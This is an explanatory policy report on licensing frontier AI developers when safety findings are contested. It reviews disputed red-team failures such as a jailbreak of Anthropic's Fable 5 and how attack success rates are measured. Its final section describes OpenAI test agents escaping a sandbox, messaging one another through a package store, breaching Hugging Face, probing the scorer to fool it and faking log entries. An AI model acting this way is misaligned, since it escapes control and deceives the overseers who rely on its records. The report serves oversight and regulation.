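# How regulators should treat contested safety incidents when licensing frontier AI developers

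## What licensing means for frontier AI and when a finding is contested

A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Banks, airlines and nuclear plants all need one. Before granting a licence, the authority examines both the plant or product and the organisation that will run it. It judges the organisation's *fitness*, meaning whether it has the competence, honesty and controls to hold a licence. Past accidents, penalties and failed safety tests are the natural evidence. Organisations often dispute that evidence, and an appeal can take years, but regulators rarely wait that long to decide on a licence. They must then decide how to treat a *contested finding*, meaning an incident account, enforcement finding or test result that the organisation still disputes through an appeal, a formal objection or a public rebuttal.

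Older industries have had decades to work out how to treat contested findings, but frontier AI has no settled rule, partly because neither the United States nor the European Union yet licenses the companies that build it. The question became practical in 2026, when AI agents belonging to one developer hacked another company, a state sued over it, and the federal government had a say in when the public could use certain models.

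### Licences, certificates and release approvals

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day, so the category changes as the technology advances, as *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) points out. Frontier developers are the companies that train these models, and the think tank puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead. Lawmakers need a more definite criterion than "most capable", and they tend to use size. A congressional draft of June 2026 reserves its main duties for companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

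People use "licensing" loosely for three different instruments. A licence in the strict sense applies to a company, which may not train or release frontier models without it. Certification is a statement by an authorised body that a company or model meets a standard. Uncertified work may remain legal, but customers, insurers and courts may hold the lack of a certificate against the developer. Release approval applies to a single model, so even a company with no past safety problems must obtain it for each model.

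A regulator with such powers makes four kinds of decision: entry (whether a new applicant gets a licence), renewal (whether an existing holder keeps it), approval of a single model, and suspension. The same contested finding can deserve different treatment in each. Refusing entry prevents a company from starting a business. Suspension takes a product away from people who already use it. A mistaken suspension costs the developer money every day, but a mistaken delay in suspending leaves the hazard in place. Renewal is due on a set date, even if an appeal is still under way. Model approval would be the most frequent decision. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. A regulator approving each model would have faced three more decisions within seven months of any dispute over the February release.

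### What exists in December 2026

American states have moved first, with disclosure laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about compliance (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Developers write these frameworks themselves. The law targets catastrophic risks, which it defines as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

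New York has the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois has SB 315. None of the three states requires developers to hold a licence to operate, so their laws do not raise the question of whether a disputed finding should count against a licence. Two Californian bills of 2025 came closer to certification. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify models and given certified developers some protection in civil suits. AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with the state.

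The European Union has stronger powers over a model already on the market. Article 93 of its AI Act (2024) lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers start in August 2026. The same article lets the Commission request mitigation measures where its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. A concern can meet that standard long before anybody has proved a breach. Before imposing a fine, however, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The Act therefore lets the Commission act on a risk earlier than it can punish a breach, but it contains no general rule on how a disputed finding affects a developer's fitness.

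In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaimed any authority to create mandatory licensing or preclearance for new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. In early August the administration finalised a "voluntary framework" for frontier developers but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress calls these steps together *de facto licensing*, meaning that the government controls whether a model may be released even though no statute creates a licence.

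The think tank is a firm critic of the administration, and its case rests on the treatment of two companies. The label fits the GPT-5.6 launch reasonably well. OpenAI agreed to the request, but it had just watched a rival's models disappear from the market and was hardly negotiating freely. The critics accept that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, but they want the power to be temporary and subject to disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Secrecy is the main problem for contested findings, because a developer that disagrees with the government's assessment of its model has no published procedure for contesting it.

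Congress has bills on frontier AI but has not passed any into law. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on 23 July 2026, would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The bill would license the reviewers rather than the developers. According to Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification and supports the bill, the government would license competing verification organisations and could revoke a licence if a verifier's work proved unreliable in practice. Fathom's summary leaves open what happens while the verifier disputes that judgement. Fathom also wants the government to have more tools for closing gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent", which suggests that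 the bill as introduced gives the government few ways to act between an audit report and an emergency.

By 1 December, the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was reworking it and might go ahead without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, according to Politico reporting summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only less strict state laws and would widen incident reporting. The bill will have to be reintroduced if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

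*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, outlines an early draft bill that Anthropic has circulated privately. Under the draft, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Registered outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of this kind. Only the Commerce Department could then act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Of all the American proposals, this one comes nearest to a rule on disputes, because the developer's objection would reach a judge before the halt took effect. This protects developers well, but its weakness is delay, which would depend on how quickly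 the judge could act and how much evidence the judge would demand.

No law or bill in this group specifies whether a licensing authority may count a finding that the developer still disputes, and neither of two academic proposals includes a rule for such findings in its design. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Markus Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) sets out three building blocks: safety standards, registration and reporting, and mechanisms to secure compliance, which could include licensing. A developer's record would reach the regulator through its reports. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that the regulator decide whether to approve a model before large-scale training and again before deployment, based on experiments on the model. The company's history therefore has a minor role. Salvador lists making the experiments reliable as one of the difficulties, and a disputed test result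 would be an example of it.

### What a developer can dispute

A developer that disputes a finding may deny that the event happened, or accept that it happened and contest its cause, its severity, whether it broke a rule, or the penalty. A licensing authority should find out which, because this determines how much of the finding is undisputed.

The Hugging Face dispute is narrow because OpenAI accepts that the incident happened but disagrees with California about its cause. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI announced the incident itself on 21 July, according to the Associated Press report *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for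 Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. If Bonta is right, the incident is strong evidence about OpenAI's fitness. If OpenAI is right, it is evidence about the whole field, and a regulator would have to put the same question to every other applicant.

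Disputes about severity can concern a model's risk level or the number of incidents. The top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal scheme for classing models by risk, is "critical". Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that, shortly after the attack, the founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, argued that the models involved had reached this level on a plain reading of the framework. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions about this. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these cases itself, and International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) rightly warns against reading them as 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A regulator that used only the total would be treating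 minor and grave events alike.

A court must now decide whether OpenAI violated California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and, if so, what the penalty should be. The state asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, along with injunctions and the surrender of profits. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the civil penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. Another way of counting violations could make it many times larger. A long dispute over the count would keep the case "contested" without casting doubt on what the agents did, and a licensing authority has little reason to ignore admitted facts just because the penalty is unsettled.

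### From allegation to final decision

Findings also differ in how far they have moved through the official process. An *allegation* is a claim that no authority has examined. In an *open investigation*, an authority has begun gathering evidence. An *agency finding* is the authority's formal conclusion, usually reached after the developer has had a chance to answer. A *first ruling* comes from a judge or tribunal independent of the agency. A *final decision* can no longer be appealed, because appeals are exhausted or the deadline for them has passed.

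The Midas Project's claim about SB 53 is a clear example of an allegation. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The company's framework called for special safeguards at that level against a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without them, breaking a commitment that SB 53 makes binding. OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident" in its compliance. It interpreted the framework as requiring the safeguards only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability.

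Both sides agree that the release happened but disagree about what the framework means. OpenAI conceded that its wording was ambiguous, while Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and saw no ambiguity. The two sides also disagree on a question of fact. OpenAI has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement, but the Midas Project argued that such evidence cannot prove the ability absent. The result may then depend on the *burden of proof*, which determines who loses if the evidence leaves a question open, and on the *standard of proof*, which is how strong the evidence must be to establish a fact.

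The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By September OpenAI faced a further claim. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project was accusing the company of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to. The assessments relate to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, adopted in May, which has risk tiers for cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to Capital's Romanian report *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), the Midas Project could find no published tiers for either release of GPT-5.6 or for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said that it complied, and pointed out that it had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project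 replied that the older framework has no separate assessment for loss of control.

No ruling on these SB 53 claims has become public. California's November suit is not a ruling, and the caption of the complaint cites the unfair competition and nuisance statutes but not SB 53. The September claim is stronger evidence than its formal status suggests, because anyone can check whether a document contains a risk tier. The February claim depends on an interpretation of the framework and a judgement about autonomy. A rule based only on procedural stage would give both claims equal weight, because both are allegations.

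An open investigation is weaker evidence against a license applicant than it may seem. On 30 September 2026 an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, confirmed an industry-wide probe of Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the probe began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so a regulator would be mistaken to treat its opening as a sign of guilt over that attack. Because the probe covers the industry, it also does little to separate one applicant from another. State investigations can be more specific. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) orders only OpenAI to respond, under the state's deceptive trade practices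 law. But an authority issues a subpoena to gather evidence, because it does not yet know whether the company broke the law.

A case can also skip a stage. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and sued in November (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). His complaint reads like an agency finding, and his office had subpoena power, but legally it is still a set of allegations, made "on information and belief", that no court has tested. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI withheld details of the incidents from his investigators, while OpenAI maintains that it has engaged constructively. If the allegation is true, the state's evidence is thin partly because OpenAI withheld information, and a rule that favored developers when evidence is thin would reward them for withholding it.

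Many cases never reach a final decision, so a regulator that waits for one may never get it. The company may settle without admitting anything, or the authority may drop the case because it lacks staff.

### Four possible rules

A licensing authority with a contested finding on its desk has four basic options.

1. It can ignore the finding until it is final. This *final-decisions-only rule* spares developers from punishment for things they did not do, and it is easy to apply. It also gives a developer with a weak case a reason to appeal, since every month of appeal is a month in which the finding does not count.

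2. It can count the finding in full, as if nobody had disputed it. The authority can then act at once, and appealing buys no delay. The cost falls on developers who turn out to be right, and the rule would be reckless if it reached down to bare allegations such as the Midas Project's.

3. It can weigh the finding by its strength, looking at the evidence behind it, the stage it has reached and the part of it that the developer disputes. OpenAI's admission that its agents broke into Hugging Face would weigh heavily under this rule, and Bonta's account of the company's culture much less until a court has tested it. The difficulty is discretion: two officials may weigh the same file differently, and a hostile government can call its hostility weighing.

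4. It can act provisionally. The authority leaves the dispute undecided and imposes an *interim measure*, a temporary restriction that lasts until the decision, or grants a *conditional licence*, which permits the activity within stated limits or subject to the outcome of the pending case. A developer accused of weak containment might go on selling its current models while it stops testing new ones with their safeguards removed. This limits the harm from an error in either direction, provided that the restriction really ends when the dispute does. In a market where a new model appears every few months, even a short one can cost a developer most of a product's life.

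## Contested red-team failures and what they show

A regulator that weighs contested findings by their strength has to know how much a failed red-team test proves. In a red-team test, people or programs act as attackers and try to get a model to do something that it or its safeguards should prevent. A technique that gets past the safeguards is a *jailbreak*. A developer can accept that its model produced the output a tester reported and still argue that the tester needed too many attempts, that the output was harmless, or that anyone could have found it elsewhere.

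### How testers arrive at a success rate

A tester starts with a list of harmful requests, each representing one goal, such as getting help with a phishing website. The tester's access limits the possible attacks. A member of the public can mostly just reword the request, while a tester with deeper access can change the model's settings or work on its internal parameters. The tester makes a number of attempts at each goal, and a person or another AI model decides which answers count as harmful. The result is the *attack success rate*. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this name is misleading, because the rate usually measures the share of goals reached, not the share of attacks that worked. A goal that took 400 attempts therefore counts as much as one that took a single attempt.

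The number of attempts can matter more than the attack. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An attack that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a 98% chance in 392. A developer who reports the 1% figure and a critic who reports the 98% figure could therefore both be telling the truth.

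Two models with the same single-attempt failure rate can also differ in how many requests they fail at least once when each request is repeated. Suppose model A has a 1% chance of failing on each of 100 requests, while model B always fails on one request and never on the other 99. Both have a 1% failure rate on a single attempt. After 100 attempts per request, A would have failed at least once on about 63% of the requests, and B still on only 1%.

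Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak worked on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, against 31% for an established attack. But they sampled 392 answers per request for their own method and only one for the older attack. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a smaller Llama 2 model. They sent each request 50 times, at a setting that makes answers more random, and succeeded on 83% of the requests. In an earlier evaluation by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88%, though with a somewhat different judge. Some of the requests classed as harmful in that evaluation were barely harmful, including one for tips on using adult dating apps.

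Human review of thousands of answers is expensive, so testers usually have an AI model judge them, which adds errors of its own. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four of these automated judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from four openly available models. On a set of answers that was half harmful and half harmless, the judges did little better than guessing. In one comparison, the attack that had looked strongest was the weakest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. That attack makes as many as 10,000 attempts per request, and more attempts produce more false alarms as well as more real failures. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers has a 63% chance of reporting at least one successful attack in 100 attempts on a model that never fails.

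The study probably understates how well the automated judges perform in everyday use, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged. But regulators will also be reviewing flagged answers, so the results are still relevant to them.

Errors can also favour the developer. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested three general chat models as judges and found that they caught between 6% and 65% of harmful answers. A purpose-built classifier caught 97%, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was not harmful. Adding one sentence of refusal before an unchanged harmful answer flipped the chat models' verdicts in 39% to 88% of cases. A developer that uses such a chat model to grade its own tests may report in good faith that its model is safer than it is.

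Grading errors distort comparisons between developers most. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that each truly fail half the time, graded by a judge that is 80% accurate on both. If the judge misses more harmful answers from one system and raises more false alarms on the other, the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. A regulator that refused a licence above a 50% failure rate would reject one of two equally safe applicants.

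It is often impossible to check a reported rate afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers frequently define their rates ambiguously and omit the calculation from the published code, and that rates can be corrected later only if the logs are very detailed. Rates for closed models are even harder to check, because developers change or withdraw the models without notice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded closed models for that reason, and because the researchers' accounts were often suspended for sending harmful requests. A licensing authority can solve both problems by requiring developers to preserve the tested version and give approved testers protected accounts.

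These criticisms apply to failure rates, not to a single well-documented example, which proves that a failure can happen but does not show how often. The dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 was about whether examples of this kind mattered.

### The Fable 5 suspension

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work, and released Fable 5 to the public with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look like dangerous hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin.

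Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way past the classifiers. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials on 11 June, according to the newsletter AI Central's *Investor and Informant*.

Officials then spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to press reports collected in Financial Express's *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. A source familiar with Anthropic's position said the company was suddenly given 90 minutes to remove it, with no earlier mention of a national security threat. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the 90 minutes were a final deadline.

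On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The administration said it feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China had already used Amazon's technique, but the basis for that suspicion was unclear. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised this with it.

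Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the government's letter contained no specifics and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It added that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without any bypass, and that thousands of hours of testing before launch had produced no *universal* jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that holding every developer to this standard would essentially stop new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is transparent and fair.

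Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government let Mythos 5 return to a group of over 100 American companies and federal agencies in late June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5, which had been on the market for three days before it went offline, came back on 1 July after nearly three weeks.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The company admits that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Users had complained about excessive refusals even at the first release, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

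### Which of Anthropic's claims others confirmed

At least one outside expert supports Anthropic's description of the bypass as narrow. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's research at Anthropic's invitation and believes she was the only outside expert to do so. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused an openly security-related request but complied when they presented the task as ordinary repair work. They still needed several manual steps to turn the answers into test scripts. She considers this everyday defensive work, not a bypass. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that she found the technique easy but judged the model's value to defenders greater than the risk.

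The claim that other models could do the same has weaker independent support. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter saying so, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. But Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues had not read the research, so their letter is informed opinion about what rival models can do. Anthropic made the direct comparison itself. It found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

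Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both are "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department had suspended the model over safeguards that its own testers rated highly. But CAISI's assessment is public only through Anthropic's account. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the controls had been lifted and said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. His statement does not settle who was right on 12 June.

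Anthropic defends itself partly by calling the behaviour in Amazon's report routine defensive work, but this is hard to reconcile with its own rules. When it later listed what Fable 5's classifiers should block, it included exploit development among the high-risk uses and said that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The code in Amazon's report therefore looks like a real failure of the safeguard, even if weaker models could have written it.

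The 99% figure also needs careful interpretation, because Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts an attacker is allowed. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic responds that whatever gets through is too vague to help an attacker, and that it monitors use to catch successful attacks. An independent tester could check both claims.

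### Questions to ask before a disputed failure counts

The Fable 5 case suggests six questions for a regulator. Can others reproduce the failure? How broad is it? What does it make possible that existing tools don't? How severe could the harm be? Has the developer fixed it? Does the tester have an interest in the outcome?

The regulator should first find out whether the failure can be reproduced, since the other answers mean little without that. It should give the developer and an independent tester the full test record, confidentially if necessary, and have people grade the output. Verbal evidence of the kind Anthropic describes can support at most a very short emergency measure, because the developer has nothing to rerun.

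The range of harmful requests that a jailbreak unlocks helps show whether a developer's safeguards have a limited gap or have failed broadly. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI security, calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a whole field, such as biological weapons. Regulators should give less weight to a narrow jailbreak, but they should not dismiss it for that reason alone, because the one thing it unlocks can still be very dangerous.

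A fix is relevant to whether a restriction should continue, but the failure stays on the developer's record. The regulator should have someone other than the developer test the fix against both the original technique and variations of it. It should also ask how many harmless requests the model refused before and after the fix. After Fable 5 returned, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". A regulator that looks only at blocked attacks will push developers towards models that are safe partly because they are less useful, including to people who repair software.

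### A shared scale for severity

Neither side in June had an agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since published a draft scale with five levels, from informational (0) to critical (4), each several times more serious than the last. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

- *capability gain*: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- *breadth*: how many different targets or tasks the same technique works on;
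- *ease of weaponisation*: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack;
- *discoverability*: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

If a finding scores zero for capability gain, scoring stops and the finding counts as informational. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum, which assessors may raise but not lower. Based on Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding, the bypass would probably score zero for capability gain.

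The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published a similar framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores from zero to three, with capability gain again the most important. The forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then. It stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero is not necessarily harmless.

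A regulator should welcome a common vocabulary but be slow to write either scale into licence conditions. Both deal with cyberattacks, so they are little help in assessing a jailbreak that yields advice on biological weapons. The companies are also drafting the scale that would be used to grade their own models. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* makes this complaint, while agreeing that the Fable 5 jailbreak was minor. Anthropic gave the most weight to the factor where its own case was strongest.

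More fundamentally, capability gain depends on what everyone else has released. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that revealed it in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, would have been serious. The same output scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Licensing disputes can last for years, so a critical finding might become trivial before the appeal ends. The regulator should use the score at the time of the failure to judge the developer's conduct, and the current score to decide whether a restriction is still necessary.

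A moving baseline also lets careless developers lower the standard for everyone. If one company's model gives dangerous help after an easy attack, the same help from a better-protected model adds little to what attackers already have, so its jailbreak will count as minor on the scale. This is a sensible way to decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, but as a licensing rule it would excuse each developer's failures because the worst developer's model has them too. A regulator should therefore also set a minimum standard that every model must meet, regardless of how other models perform.

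### The tester's interests

Amazon was not a neutral tester. As AI Central notes, it has invested more than $8 billion in Anthropic and hosts Anthropic's models on its cloud, but it also sells competing models. A shutdown hurts Amazon as an investor but may help it as a seller of rival models. Politico's source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, which would make the warning look less like a rival's initiative. According to AI Central, at least five other companies contacted officials on the same two days.

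Few testers would remain if regulators excluded everyone with an interest in the result. Anthropic ran the tests that cleared its own model, and it chose the outside expert who read Amazon's research. FAR.AI does pre-release testing for many of the developers it ranks. A conflict of interest can affect which models a tester examines, how generously the tester grades a borderline answer, and whether the finding goes to the developer or straight to the government, but it cannot make a reproducible output false. Regulators should therefore require testers to disclose their ties, and should repeat the decisive tests themselves. When a test cannot be repeated and the finding rests on the tester's judgement, they should give a commercial rival's report noticeably less weight.

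### A flawed model or an unfit developer

One successful jailbreak is poor evidence that a developer is unfit to hold a licence. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, tested 39 models, and all of them did worse under jailbreak attack than in ordinary safety testing. A rule that disqualified developers for any failure would exclude the whole field.

Giving different developers' models the same test can still show which are easier to jailbreak. FAR.AI used publicly documented techniques to build 1,000 randomly assembled and 500 expert-guided attacks, which it ran against each of four leading models. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it found 448 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and 249 in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, while spending more than $14,200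 on each of the other two models turned up none. FAR.AI published these results four weeks after Anthropic added its new classifier, so they do not show how strong Fable 5's safeguards were on 12 June.

The result counts against the developers of Grok and Gemini because the attacks were already public and their competitors had already learned to stop them. FAR.AI says existing engineering could have prevented the weaknesses. If an independent tester confirmed them, a regulator could fairly ask why those companies had not fixed them. A new technique that breaks every model is weaker evidence against any one company, because it mainly shows the limits of current defenses.

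How a developer responds to a jailbreak report is better evidence of its fitness for a license than the jailbreak itself. Gleave and co-authors write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to testers but contest severity, decide alone how quickly to update their safeguards, and do not guarantee any action. They add that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Gleave heads FAR.AI and has an interest in a better system for testers, but a regulator can check these claims against the developers' own records. It should look at whether outsiders can report a flaw, how long serious flaws stay open, and whether the company described its safeguards honestly before anyone broke them.

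Anthropic does fairly well by this measure. By its own account it doubled the staff working on safeguards before the launch, and it warned publicly that people would find jailbreaks. Its quick fix is weaker evidence, because the government was keeping the company's best models off the market at the time. Anthropic's reported refusal to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily should not count against it, since it obeyed once the order was legally binding. If regulators punished developers for refusing informal requests, it would be risky to contest any finding.

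A good red-team result also doesn't prove that a developer is fit to be licensed. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack that FAR.AI tried, but FAR.AI published that result in the same month that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The safeguards that stop users from misusing a model are different from the controls that keep a developer's own agents inside a test environment, so a developer can be good at one and bad at the other.

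## Contested incidents and the incentive to report them

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each announced that their models had broken into another organisation's computer systems during security tests. People still disagree about why the models got out of the test environment, who should have stopped them, and how badly the incidents reflect on the developers. A regulator that records only that a developer admitted an incident therefore learns very little about whether that developer is fit to hold a licence.

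### Two accounts of the Hugging Face breach

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a given flaw in a program to obtain a secret string. OpenAI ran the test in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to have no open internet connection, and switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking. Many of the tasks were probably impossible to solve as intended. Agents looking for another way found that they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, a store of software packages that they all used. They exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, found exposed Hugging Face login credentials, and gained access to the company's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

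Two reports published on 26 August both attribute most of the attack to an unreleased research model and a small part to GPT-5.6 Sol. One is by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack.

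The two accounts differ on what the agents wanted. OpenAI describes models trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to compute the flags, but wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. When an AI tool sorted 100 of the agents by main motive, about 60 wanted to learn about the scorer and about 30 wanted solutions. The investigators had no time to check this sorting carefully, and most of the agents showed an interest in both. The difference still matters for a licence. Stealing answers is ordinary cheating, but learning to fool a grader is closer to evading oversight, and isolating the test more securely will not fix it.

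The reports also differ on whether tampering affected the records. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another, in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. All the examples they found were small trials of the technique. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors rely on different records from those it handed over, so a regulator would have to ask which records OpenAI meant.

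The most important dispute for judging OpenAI's fitness is whether the company should have foreseen the attack. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of circumstances, but its own chronology makes this hard to accept. Agents in training were leaving each other notes in Artifactory by mid-May, and by 26 May they had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which the staff on call traced to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents overloaded Artifactory, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken administrator-level control of it. The company made repairs and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet again the next day.

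OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats them as warnings the company missed. Alerts look clearer in hindsight than they do to the person on call. Even so, this chronology, which comes from OpenAI as the defendant, is better evidence for California's claim of foreseeability than the breach itself.

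The outside investigators could not help answer this question. They took no payment and spent six days at OpenAI, but OpenAI set the dates they covered and could redact any non-public information. Under their agreement with the company, the investigation did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI responded. They had no access to the main model, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, so their own report cannot confirm it.

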